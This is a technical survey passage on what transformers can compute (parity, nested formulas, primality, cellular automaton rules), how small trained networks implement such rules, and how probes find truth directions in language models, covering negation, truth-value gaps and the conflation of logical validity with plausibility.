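The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd number of 1s. No AC⁰ circuit family can compute parity for all lengths, and this has been proved without unproved assumptions. A TC⁰ circuit family can compute it by counting. Let Tₖ be 1 if the string contains at least *k* ones and 0 otherwise. Then T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − … is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. For 1011, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1.

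A nested formula such as "(true and false) or not (true and true)" is harder because the outer operations need the results of the inner ones. NC¹ circuits can evaluate such formulas, since any formula can be rearranged to have a depth of about log *n*. Formula evaluation is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so a TC⁰ circuit for it would make the two classes equal. The limit for transformers with logarithmic precision therefore depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) bases its hardness result on standard assumptions of this kind. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (March 2026) still treated the limits of general TC⁰ circuits on its tree-shaped task as an open question.

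Allender, Saks and Shparlinski proved in 2001 that AC⁰ circuits can't recognise primes written in binary. TC⁰ circuits can divide one long number by another, but the number of divisors to test in trial division grows exponentially with the number of digits. Before the AI proofs of 2026, nobody had found a TC⁰ circuit for primality or shown that none exists.

| Model | Parity | Nested formulas | Primality |
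|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, hard attention or fixed precision (AC⁰) | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| One pass, softmax attention, about log *n* bits (TC⁰) | not excluded | impossible if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | not excluded, but trial division doesn't fit |
| Polynomially many written steps | possible | possible | possible |

"Impossible" here means that no single model of that kind works for inputs of every length. A large enough network could store the answers for every number up to 999,999, so these theorems don't explain why models fail on numbers in that range.

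### Whether the proofs of 2026 changed these limits

One of the AI proofs, released by Anthropic in November 2026, is of the generalised Riemann hypothesis (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The hypothesis guarantees that Miller's test, a primality test from the 1970s, is correct for every number. To test a number, now called *n*, it takes each base up to 2(ln *n*)², raises it to large powers, and examines the remainders on division by *n*. A 100-digit number needs about 106,000 bases, compared with up to 10⁵⁰ trial divisors, and a circuit could test all the bases at once. But the usual way to compute each power takes about 330 squarings in sequence, and that number grows with the number of digits, so the test still doesn't fit into a fixed number of layers.

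Anthropic and OpenAI also proved VP ≠ VNP that month. That theorem is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, so it doesn't settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the results in OpenAI's earlier release, which solved 372 open problems, brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer.

The result closest to ordinary circuits may be OpenAI's lower bound for checking whether a list contains duplicates. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) conditionally extends the bound to Boolean circuits with two-input gates, whose size would have to grow faster than the length of the list. A TC⁰ circuit can still do the check, because it can have any polynomial size and can compare all pairs of items at once.

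### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out its reasoning runs a new forward pass for every token, so a thousand tokens allow a thousand passes in sequence. The model can use these passes to evaluate nested formulas from the inside out, or to do the squarings in Miller's test one after another.

He and colleagues tested the difference on small transformers that had to multiply sequences of elements from a finite group. The hardest group was A₅, which consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects. Four-layer models that wrote the running product after each element were right at every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these written products, accuracy fell to chance, which is 1 in 60 for A₅. Models trained without written steps did well only on short sequences, though models with more layers could handle longer ones.

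He and colleagues say that no fixed-depth computation can beat chance on long A₅ sequences. For models with logarithmic precision, this claim again depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because an NC¹ circuit can compute the product by multiplying the elements in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on.

They also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. These drops are weaker evidence that the models needed the sequential steps, because finished reasoning often contains the answer and the model can copy it. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

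### Long inputs that differ in one symbol

Softmax attention has another weakness on long inputs, which Hahn described in 2020. If all the attention scores lie between −B and B, the weight on any one of *n* positions is at most e²ᴮ/*n*. With B = 2, that is at most 5.5% for 1,000 positions and 0.055% for 100,000.

Changing one symbol far from the end of the input therefore changes the average by an amount proportional to 1/*n*. Later layers can magnify this change only by a bounded factor if the model's functions are smooth with bounded slopes, so the final states for the two inputs get closer together as *n* grows. But flipping any bit reverses the parity, so a model that computes parity correctly must put these states on opposite sides of the decision boundary. At least one of them must then have a logit margin that shrinks towards zero.

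Rounding can then erase the difference. In bfloat16, a common number format for language models, neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so a change of 0.0005 to an entry of that size would usually disappear. This is one reason the theorems let precision grow with input length.

A model can avoid the problem if the answer depends on one symbol that is easy to locate, such as the last digit of a number when testing for divisibility by 2. To put 90% of its weight on one of *n* positions, a head must score that position ln(9(*n* − 1)) higher than the others, assuming the others have equal scores. The required gap grows slowly, from 9.1 for 1,000 positions to 16 for a million. This doesn't help with parity, because every symbol matters equally. The validity of a long proof also depends on every line, but a model that writes out its work can check the lines one at a time.

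### Learning an XOR rule with one case withheld

These limits concern inputs that grow without bound, so they don't stop a transformer from learning a rule about three bits. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether a transformer could learn such a rule exactly even if one of its cases was missing from the training labels.

The task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change together. Under Rule 150, a cell's next value is the XOR of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The rule has eight cases, and Gray withheld one at a time. If the withheld pattern is 110, the others look like this:

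| Bits that differ from 110 | Patterns | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (withheld) | 110 | 0 |
| 1 | 010, 100, 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 101 | 0 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 |

Flipping any one bit reverses the XOR, so the hidden pattern's three nearest neighbours all have the opposite answer. Suppose a method lets the seven visible patterns vote, with weights *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ *w*₃ ≥ 0 at distances 1, 2 and 3. If the right answer is 0, the votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 equal 3*w*₁ − 3*w*₂ + *w*₃, which is never negative, so the method answers 1 or ties. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including random forests and kernel regression.

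Gray trained two-layer transformers on rows of 101 cells over four time steps. The training loss ignored every cell where the withheld pattern occurred. But the model's predictions for one row became its input for the next, so a wrong value for the withheld pattern caused errors in visible cells later. A separate calculation showed that two time steps were enough to determine the withheld values in every sample.

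A run counted as a success if it got at least 70% of the withheld cases right. After 220 passes through the data, 47 of 60 runs had succeeded, compared with 8 of 80 after 50 passes. All ten of the longer runs succeeded for each of four patterns, but only three of ten did for 000 and four of ten for 111. Gray left the other two patterns, 010 and 101, out of the longer runs, though four of ten shorter runs had succeeded for each. Accuracy averaged 71.5% across all 60 longer runs, so the successful ones averaged at most about 91%. Some runs reached 100%, but many of the others had not learned the exact rule.

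Gray examined two of the perfect runs in detail. The first step was to fit a polynomial in the three bits to each model's output. With L, C and R for the left, centre and right bits, XOR is

L + C + R − 2(LC + LR + CR) + 4LCR.

The fitted coefficients for the products of bits ranged from −25.3 to 46.1, close to the expected ratio of −2 to 4. A polynomial with eight coefficients can match any function of three bits, so the zero error that Gray also stresses adds little. The fit confirms that the models compute XOR, and Gray doesn't claim that it identifies a unique circuit.

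Other tests give a rough idea of where the computation happens. Ablating the first layer cut accuracy from 100% to 20.5% in one model and 13.1% in the other, and ablating the second cut it to zero, but such large drops are not surprising in a network with only two layers. Linear probes gave more specific evidence, recovering the XOR with 57% accuracy after the first layer and 98% after the second. One neuron in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0. This neuron is much closer to an exact concept detector than the neurons for names and phrases in large language models.

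Gray's second experiment used chains of two operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each operation was one of seven, including XOR and a one-bit shift, and Gray held out each of the 49 ordered pairs in turn. The transformers averaged 41.8% on the held-out pairs, while the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. However, a program that estimated a table for each operation from the training data and then tried every pair scored at least 99% on the seven pairs for which Gray lists results. The data therefore contained enough information to solve the task almost perfectly, and the transformers used only part of it.

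### How smooth parts compute an exact rule

Gray also proves that one standard transformer block can compute any rule on three neighbouring bits exactly, for a ring of W cells. Apart from layer normalisation, which only rescales the vectors, the construction works as follows:

1. The input vectors represent each bit as −1 or 1 and each position as a point on a circle.
2. One attention head looks for the position on the left and another for the position on the right. Multiplying their scores by a large constant puts a share *ρ* of the weight on the right cell, with *ρ* as close to 1 as needed.
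3. Each head outputs a weighted average of −1s and 1s. If *ρ* = 0.9, the result has the correct sign and a size of at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
4. The feed-forward layer has one neuron for each of the eight patterns. It adds the three values, with signs reversed where its pattern has a 0, subtracts a threshold and outputs zero if the result is negative.
5. The final score adds the active neuron's output if the rule gives 1 for that pattern and subtracts it if the rule gives 0. The sign of the score is the answer.

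Suppose the three values are 0.8, −1 and 0.9, and the threshold is 1.8. The neuron for 101 gets 0.8 + 1 + 0.9 − 1.8 = 0.9. The neuron for 111 gets 0.8 − 1 + 0.9 − 1.8 = −1.1, so it outputs zero, as do the other six neurons. The attention heads are slightly inaccurate, but the threshold keeps the error from affecting the answer.

The proof covers one fixed width at a time. Positions on the circle get closer together as the ring gets longer, so the scores must get larger. With 101 cells, a *ρ* of 0.9 requires a scale of about 1,500, and a ring ten times as long would need about 100 times that. Gray also shows that a stack of T blocks can apply T such rules in sequence, which is consistent with the depth limit. The proof shows that a transformer can represent these rules but doesn't show that it will learn them.

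### What small trained networks learn

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, looked for a known algorithm inside networks trained to add 1 to a binary number. Each output bit is the XOR of the input bit and a carry, which is 1 if all the lower bits are 1. For example, 1011 becomes 1100. The algorithm comes from a proof about hard attention, but there is no such guarantee for the softmax attention in the trained models.

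Two-layer transformers got every test number right at each length from 8 to 24 bits. The researchers then swapped single directions in the hidden states between inputs, as described earlier for the carry in ordinary addition. At 16 bits, the output matched the algorithm after 98% of swaps for the input bit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the output bit. An untrained network stayed at chance, which was 50%.

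The carry result is the most informative, because changing the output bit's own representation would almost certainly change the output. Linear probes could also decode all three values with at least 97% accuracy, but after swaps along the probes' directions, the model's output matched the algorithm's only 68 to 82% of the time. The researchers trained a separate model for each length, so the results don't show that any model could handle numbers longer than those it was trained on.

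*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026, *PLOS One*) analysed a small transformer that applied newly defined functions. A prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and illustrate the function S with "B S D = pink blue pink". The model then has to work out "A S B". Since S outputs the colour on its right, then the one on its left, then the one on its right again, the answer is "blue red blue". The model got 94% of 2,000 new problems right.

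Tang and colleagues traced the computation through individual attention heads. One group of heads identifies which argument position each colour in the example came from. Another links the colours in the new problem to those positions, and the last heads copy the colours out in the required order. When the researchers swapped the position information for A and B, attention moved from red to blue as predicted, but accuracy fell only to 76% because other heads partly duplicated the circuit.

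The circuit reuses one procedure for many functions, and linear probes detected no representation of the individual functions. This reuse is a simple form of compositionality, but it depends on a fixed layout. Accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed from "A S B" to "S A B".

### Forcing states to be discrete

A threshold could remove small errors in one step, but they may build up over many steps. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether forcing the hidden states to be discrete would prevent this. Their problems define variables in terms of other variables, with all arithmetic done modulo 23. If one variable is 22 and another is 8, their product is 176, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 23. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every variable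 right.

The researchers applied the same transformer block repeatedly, repeating it more times for problems with longer chains of dependence. This lets the model avoid the fixed-depth limit without writing out any text. During training, they gave the model the values it should have reached after each repetition. In the discrete version, the model also had to choose one option for each of four properties of a token: its type, variable name, operation and value. The program discarded the continuous state and built a new one from these choices.

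All the models were trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. Ordinary transformers that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect up to 32 variables, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond about 40. The repeated block with continuous states did better, although its accuracy fell slowly as the problems grew. Making the states discrete improved the results considerably. Also training the model to correct deliberately corrupted values made it nearly perfect at every size.

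Altabaa and colleagues attribute the advantage of discrete states to their removing noise. Choosing the highest-scoring value erases any error too small to change the choice, whereas a continuous state passes the error on. But discrete states can make learning harder. On a larger rule in Gray's experiments, models that fed their predicted probabilities into the next step got 96.7% of the withheld cases right, compared with 65.5% when Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1. Rounding blocks the training signal that would otherwise pass back through the predictions. Altabaa and colleagues could still train with discrete states because they supplied the correct values at every step. They also chose the four properties themselves, so the experiment shows the benefit of a suitable set of discrete states but not that a language model would develop one from ordinary text.

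## The truth of a statement and of its negation

Negation creates an XOR problem for language models. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" are true, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in France" are false. A sentence of this form is true if the city is in the country or if the sentence contains "not", but not if both hold. A model that represents truth consistently has to combine these two conditions.

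A probe that had learned only whether the names in a statement are associated with each other would classify every statement without "not" correctly and every statement with "not" incorrectly. Testing the probe on new subjects would not reveal this mistake, because truth and association agree in statements without "not" on any subject. Adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement but leaves the association between the names unchanged. Researchers who know whether the original statement is true also know whether its negation is.

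### How researchers find a truth direction

The simplest *truth direction* is the average last-token hidden state of true statements minus the average for false ones. The reading for a new statement is the dot product of its hidden state with this direction.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares the hidden states of paired sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one state from the other removes most of what the sentences share, and singular value decomposition finds the direction along which these differences are largest. Swapping the sentences in a pair just reverses the sign of their difference, so the method needs labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true".

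Small details of the set-up affect the results. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop so that both states in a pair came from the same token. Without the full stop, the last tokens were words like "star" and "planet", and the AUROC averaged 0.534 in the embeddings of six models, before the first layer.

A single direction also works less well on mixed material. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, while a full linear probe reached 0.989. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the single direction fell to 0.638 and the probe to 0.841. Missing knowledge explains part of the drop, since the model could complete only 64 of 200 facts sampled from one of those datasets. But the gap between the two methods also widened, which suggests that the best direction differs between kinds of facts.

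### Truth and association as separate directions

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation for why probes like Levinstein and Herrmann's fail on negated statements. As Vicidomini summarises it, truth occupies a two-dimensional space, with one direction that indicates truth for all statements and a "polarity direction" whose meaning reverses when a statement is negated.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *a* be 1 if the words belong together and −1 if they don't. Suppose the relevant part of the hidden state is *τ***g** + *a***c**, where **g** and **c** are fixed perpendicular vectors. Without "not", *a* equals *τ*, so subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction proportional to **g** + **c**. With "not", *a* equals −*τ*, and the same subtraction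 gives a direction proportional to **g** − **c**. Adding these two directions leaves only **g**, the general truth direction. Subtracting them leaves only **c**, so the "polarity direction" tracks whether the words belong together rather than whether the sentence contains "not".

The table gives the readings if **g** has length 1 and **c** has length 1.5.

| Sentence | True? | Parts along **g** and **c** | Reading along **g** + **c** | Reading along **g** |
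|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1, 1.5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | −1, −1.5 | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1, 1.5 | 1.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | 1, −1.5 | −1.25 | 1 |

A probe fitted to the first two rows gets the other two backwards. If **c** had length 0.5 instead, a probe fitted the same way would get all four right. The sign of the probe's reading on negated sentences depends on which of the two parts is larger.

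Vicidomini's measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B are consistent with this account. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If the two directions had the same length, this implies that the association part was about 1.6 times as long as the truth part. When Vicidomini ran the decomposition on affirmative and negated pairs together, without marking which were negated, the leading direction was almost parallel to the polarity direction (a cosine of 0.959), as expected if the association part is larger.

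The 0.954 is the most important of these numbers, because no linear probe can compute an XOR from separate features for association and negation. Let *a* be 1 for association and −1 for no association, let *p* be 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it, and let the score be *wa* + *vp* + *b*. The scores of the two kinds of true sentence sum to 2*b*, as do those of the two kinds of false sentence, so the true ones can't all score above zero while the false ones all score below it. If one linear direction separates true sentences from false ones both with and without "not", the model has already combined association with negation. The evidence for this comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

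### Negation across eight Llama models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the failure on negated statements depends on the model. Their statements covered six topics: classes of animals ("The salmon is a fish"), locations of cities, symbols of chemical elements, scientific facts, home countries of inventors and meanings of Spanish words. For each topic, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

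| Model | Successful topics (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the models, not the probes. In support, they note that the type of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards.

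The success criterion is very weak, because an AUROC of 0.51 counts the same as a perfect score. It also doesn't distinguish a probe that finds nothing from one that ranks the statements in reverse. If the readings for Llama-2-7B had been noise, each topic would have had about an even chance of success, and the chance of all six failing would have been about 1 in 64. Its probes probably ranked negated statements in reverse, as Vicidomini's did.

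Two features of the design may have made the smaller models look worse. The training and test statements contained the same facts, so a probe that partly memorised "Krasnodar" and "Russia" as true would tend to call "Krasnodar is not in Russia" true. The researchers also probed only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this measure had a clear peak only for the Spanish words, so the chosen layer may have been poor for the other topics.

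As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on the animal statements. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The separation on this topic therefore comes from the model's training. But training also teaches a model which words belong together, so this control doesn't show whether the probes detect truth or word association.

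### "And", "or" and questions

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on all the simple statements, with and without "not", and tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. Scores were lower for "or" than for "and" on animals, elements and Spanish words. The researchers take this as a sign that "or" is harder for the model.

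These results don't show that the model computes the truth of the combination. A probe that only counted how many of the two parts are true would have an AUROC of 1 in both tests, because it would rank every true statement above every false one within the "and" statements and within the "or" statements. Yet it would give the same reading to "the salmon is a fish and the whale is a fish" and to the version with "or", although only the second is true. Even a probe that used only the second part would have an AUROC of 0.83 in both tests if all four combinations of true and false were equally common. A better test would use one threshold for simple, "and" and "or" statements, and would check that no "and" statement gets a higher reading than either of its parts.

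Probes trained on simple statements also worked to some degree on answers to questions. The researchers sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, so it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones. Whatever the probe measures is related to truth in both formats, but its threshold for statements is far too lenient for these answers.

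### What fine-tuning changes

Laubrock found a case in which the reading changed sign during a model's training. Besides the German texts described earlier, the study used 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and 748 pairs of negated statements. The table compares two base models with the versions their developers fine-tuned on example conversations. It shows AUROC values converted from Laubrock's *d′*, a measure of sensitivity from psychology.

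| Reading of the negated statements | OLMo 2 7B, base | OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | Apertus 1.5 8B, base | Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on simple statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Within a set of negated statements, the true ones are exactly those whose words don't belong together, so a probe can get a perfect score by treating weak association as a sign of truth. The first row therefore doesn't support Laubrock's conclusion that the base models had already combined each fact with the negation and merely failed to use the result. The second row is more informative because the probe has to keep the sign it learned on simple statements. In both base models it ranked most negated statements the wrong way round, and after fine-tuning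 it ranked most of them correctly. In the two-part picture, this would mean that fine-tuning made the truth part larger than the association part.

The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the negated statements perfectly without fine-tuning, and further training made OLMo 3 slightly worse. Bao and colleagues found that chat training changed the number of successful topics only for the largest model. Laubrock suggests that OLMo 2 and Apertus may have improved because the fine-tuning data for each included over 2,000 requests to judge whether a statement is true.

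To find where the improvement arises, Laubrock patched hidden states from the fine-tuned version of each model into its base version. In OLMo 2, replacing only the statement's states at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. By layer 16, replacing the states after the statement produced almost all of it. The pattern was similar when the question came after the statement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes a negated statement before the question appears. In Apertus, replacing the statement's states never produced more than 23% of the improvement, and most of the improvement arose at the tokens just before the answer.

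Laubrock also steered the states at the answer position along the direction separating true from false negated statements. In both fine-tuned models, this shifted the answers more than steering along control directions did, but it had no clear effect in the base models. Laubrock regards this as a consistency check rather than independent evidence.

### How "not" reaches the output

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. Each pair had one sentence with a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and one without it. The models preferred the right continuation for 92 to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. For example, some continued "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation still shifted the logit margin towards the right answer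 in at least 95% of pairs, but often not by enough to change the answer.

Part of the cause is attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur with the negated one. The researchers disabled this attention from some layer onwards by letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated sentences rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, to between 64% and 69%. They report the best layer for each model, so the gains are somewhat larger than they would be on new sentences.

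They then traced how Llama-3.1-8B handles "not" correctly:

1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a linear classifier can tell almost perfectly whether that word is negated.
2. Attention around layer 14 carries a representation of the negated phrase to the last token. Disabling attention there sharply lowers accuracy.
3. Later feed-forward layers raise the logits of words that fit the phrase.

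The second step could work by suppressing the negated concept or by constructing a new one in its place. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the attention outputs by the unembedding matrix to see which words they promote and suppress. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". Words related to the negated phrase were among the ten most promoted for over 80% of prompts, while words related to the original concept were among the ten most suppressed for over 30%. The researchers conclude that models use both mechanisms, but mainly construction.

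The comparison somewhat favours construction, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "Asia", and one match in any of nine layers was enough. The mechanism also differs from logical negation. Replacing "not in Asia" with "America" helps finish a sentence, but "not in Asia" is equally true of Paris and Cairo. A representation of truth under negation has to reverse the truth value of the whole statement, and substituting a typical alternative doesn't do that.

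### Unfamiliar wording

Consistency also requires a reading to hold when the wording of a statement changes but its meaning doesn't. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten models by adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering words to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its *perplexity*, which is higher when the model gives the statement's tokens lower probabilities.

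In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes on simple statements started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. Translating the statements also lowered the AUROC, even though the translations weren't measurably less familiar. The decline was just as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain it. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama had the best results in Bao and colleagues' negation test, so a model can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another.

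Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered version of the statements, so the lower scores mean that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that an old probe no longer fitted. Some alterations may have removed necessary information, since a badly misspelt name may no longer identify a city. The researchers also acknowledge that some alterations are unnatural.

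Negation was the exception, leaving both the perplexity and the non-linear probe's AUROC unchanged. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probes, not the models' representations. Bao and colleagues conclude the opposite. Retraining explains much of the disagreement, because a probe retrained on negated statements can reverse its sign, as in the first row of Laubrock's results. The unchanged AUROC therefore shows that true and false negated statements remain separable, but not that the same probe works for both a statement and its negation.

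### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these tests assume that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Suppose three of five patients improved after taking a drug. Then neither "the patients improved" nor "the patients didn't improve" is true. Linguists call this a *truth-value gap*. "All the patients improved" has no gap and is false. Gaps can also arise with exact concepts. "The numbers on the list are prime" has a gap if the list contains 89, 91 and 97, although each number is either prime or not.

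*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An et al., 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 such situations. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Neither". On average, they answered "Neither" to both the statement and its negation in 5% of situations, and no model did so in more than 15%. They answered "False" to the negated statement in 84% of cases. They could classify the facts correctly, since they were at least 96% accurate on the versions with "all" and "not all".

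The models' written reasoning suggests that the gap disappears when they restate the positive statement with "all" or a similar word. They had done this in 92% of the cases where they called the positive statement false, and the restated version is false. Explaining the rule in the prompt raised the share of correct pairs from 1% to 56% in Yi-1.5, but in Llama-3.1 it raised the share of situations where the model called both statements false from 54% to 99%. People also reject both statements when they can only answer yes or no, as 23 of 25 adults did in an earlier experiment that Nakshbandi and colleagues cite, but the models mistakenly treat "not true" as "false" even when they have a third option.

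These statements also complicate the requirement that P(*s*) + P(not *s*) = 1. If a probe read 0 for both "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve", the sum would be 0 and the probe would count as inconsistent, although neither statement is true. Readings of 0.5 for both would meet the requirement, but a probe may also read 0.5 when the model lacks the information to answer, which isn't the case here because the prompt states all the facts. A suitable probe would need three classes, and its test set would need both statements with gaps and statements with unknown truth values. Nakshbandi and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether the hidden states distinguish a gap from a falsehood.

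## Whether a conclusion follows from its premises

A truth probe can classify a single statement, but whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends on how the statements relate to each other. A conclusion is a *logical consequence* of its premises, and the argument is *valid*, if no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion, but only if at least one premise is false.

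### Valid arguments with false conclusions

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) illustrates the four combinations of validity and truth with syllogisms, which are arguments that link three categories through two premises.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
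| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

"Some dogs are cats" is false, but it follows from the premises "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs". The researchers assume that every category has at least one member, so if both premises were true, at least one canine would be both a dog and a cat. "Some dogs are canines" is true, but it doesn't follow from "no dogs are cats" and "no canines are cats". Replacing "canines" with "parrots" keeps the premises true but changes the conclusion to "some dogs are parrots", which is false. Logicians call such a case a *countermodel*, and a single one proves that an argument is invalid.

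A program can determine whether any syllogism is valid. A syllogism has three categories, so there are seven kinds of thing that belong to at least one of them, depending on which categories each belongs to. The truth of each sentence depends only on which of these kinds exist, so the program has to check at most 2⁷ = 128 situations. Validity is harder to check in richer languages, and no program can decide it for every argument in full first-order logic.

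*LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark whose answers come from an automated solver, separately tests judging validity, constructing countermodels and translating sentences into logical notation. Leading models did well at judging validity but had substantial weaknesses in the other two skills. A model that applied the definition of validity should be able to describe a countermodel for an argument it rejects, so correct verdicts alone are weak evidence that a model applies the definition.

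### How plausibility affects the verdict

People tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported that people and language models both judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of this *content effect* inside ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. The table shows the accuracy of two models when answering directly and after writing out their reasoning.

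| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

When they answered directly, both models rejected about 39% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. Written reasoning removed most of this bias.

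The researchers then computed a *validity vector*, the average last-token state before the answer "valid" minus the average before "invalid". They computed a *plausibility vector* in the same way from prompts that showed only a conclusion and asked whether it was true. In the late layers, where steering with these vectors worked, the cosine between them averaged 0.48 to 0.64 in these two models. The validity vector's cosines with vectors for two unrelated yes-or-no concepts were between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector in some late layers often reversed a model's answer about validity, and doing the same with the validity vector often reversed its answer about truth.

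Part of the similarity arises because Bertolazzi and colleagues built the validity vector by grouping arguments by the model's verdict instead of by actual validity. About 42% of the syllogisms were valid, so the accuracies in the table imply that about 70% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had true conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore includes some of the difference in plausibility in the validity vector. This effect is larger in models with a stronger content effect, which may explain some of the reported correlation between the content effect and the cosine.

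The steering result doesn't have this problem, because the plausibility vector came from separate prompts. But "true" and "valid" are both favourable verdicts, and steering had almost no effect in the early layers. The late layers may contain a general direction for approving whatever the prompt asks about. Steering along it would then change both kinds of answer, even if the model had computed validity and plausibility separately. Asking for arbitrary labels, such as "A" for valid and "B" for invalid, would help test this. Similarity between the vectors also can't be the whole cause of the content effect, because written reasoning greatly reduced the effect without significantly changing the similarity.

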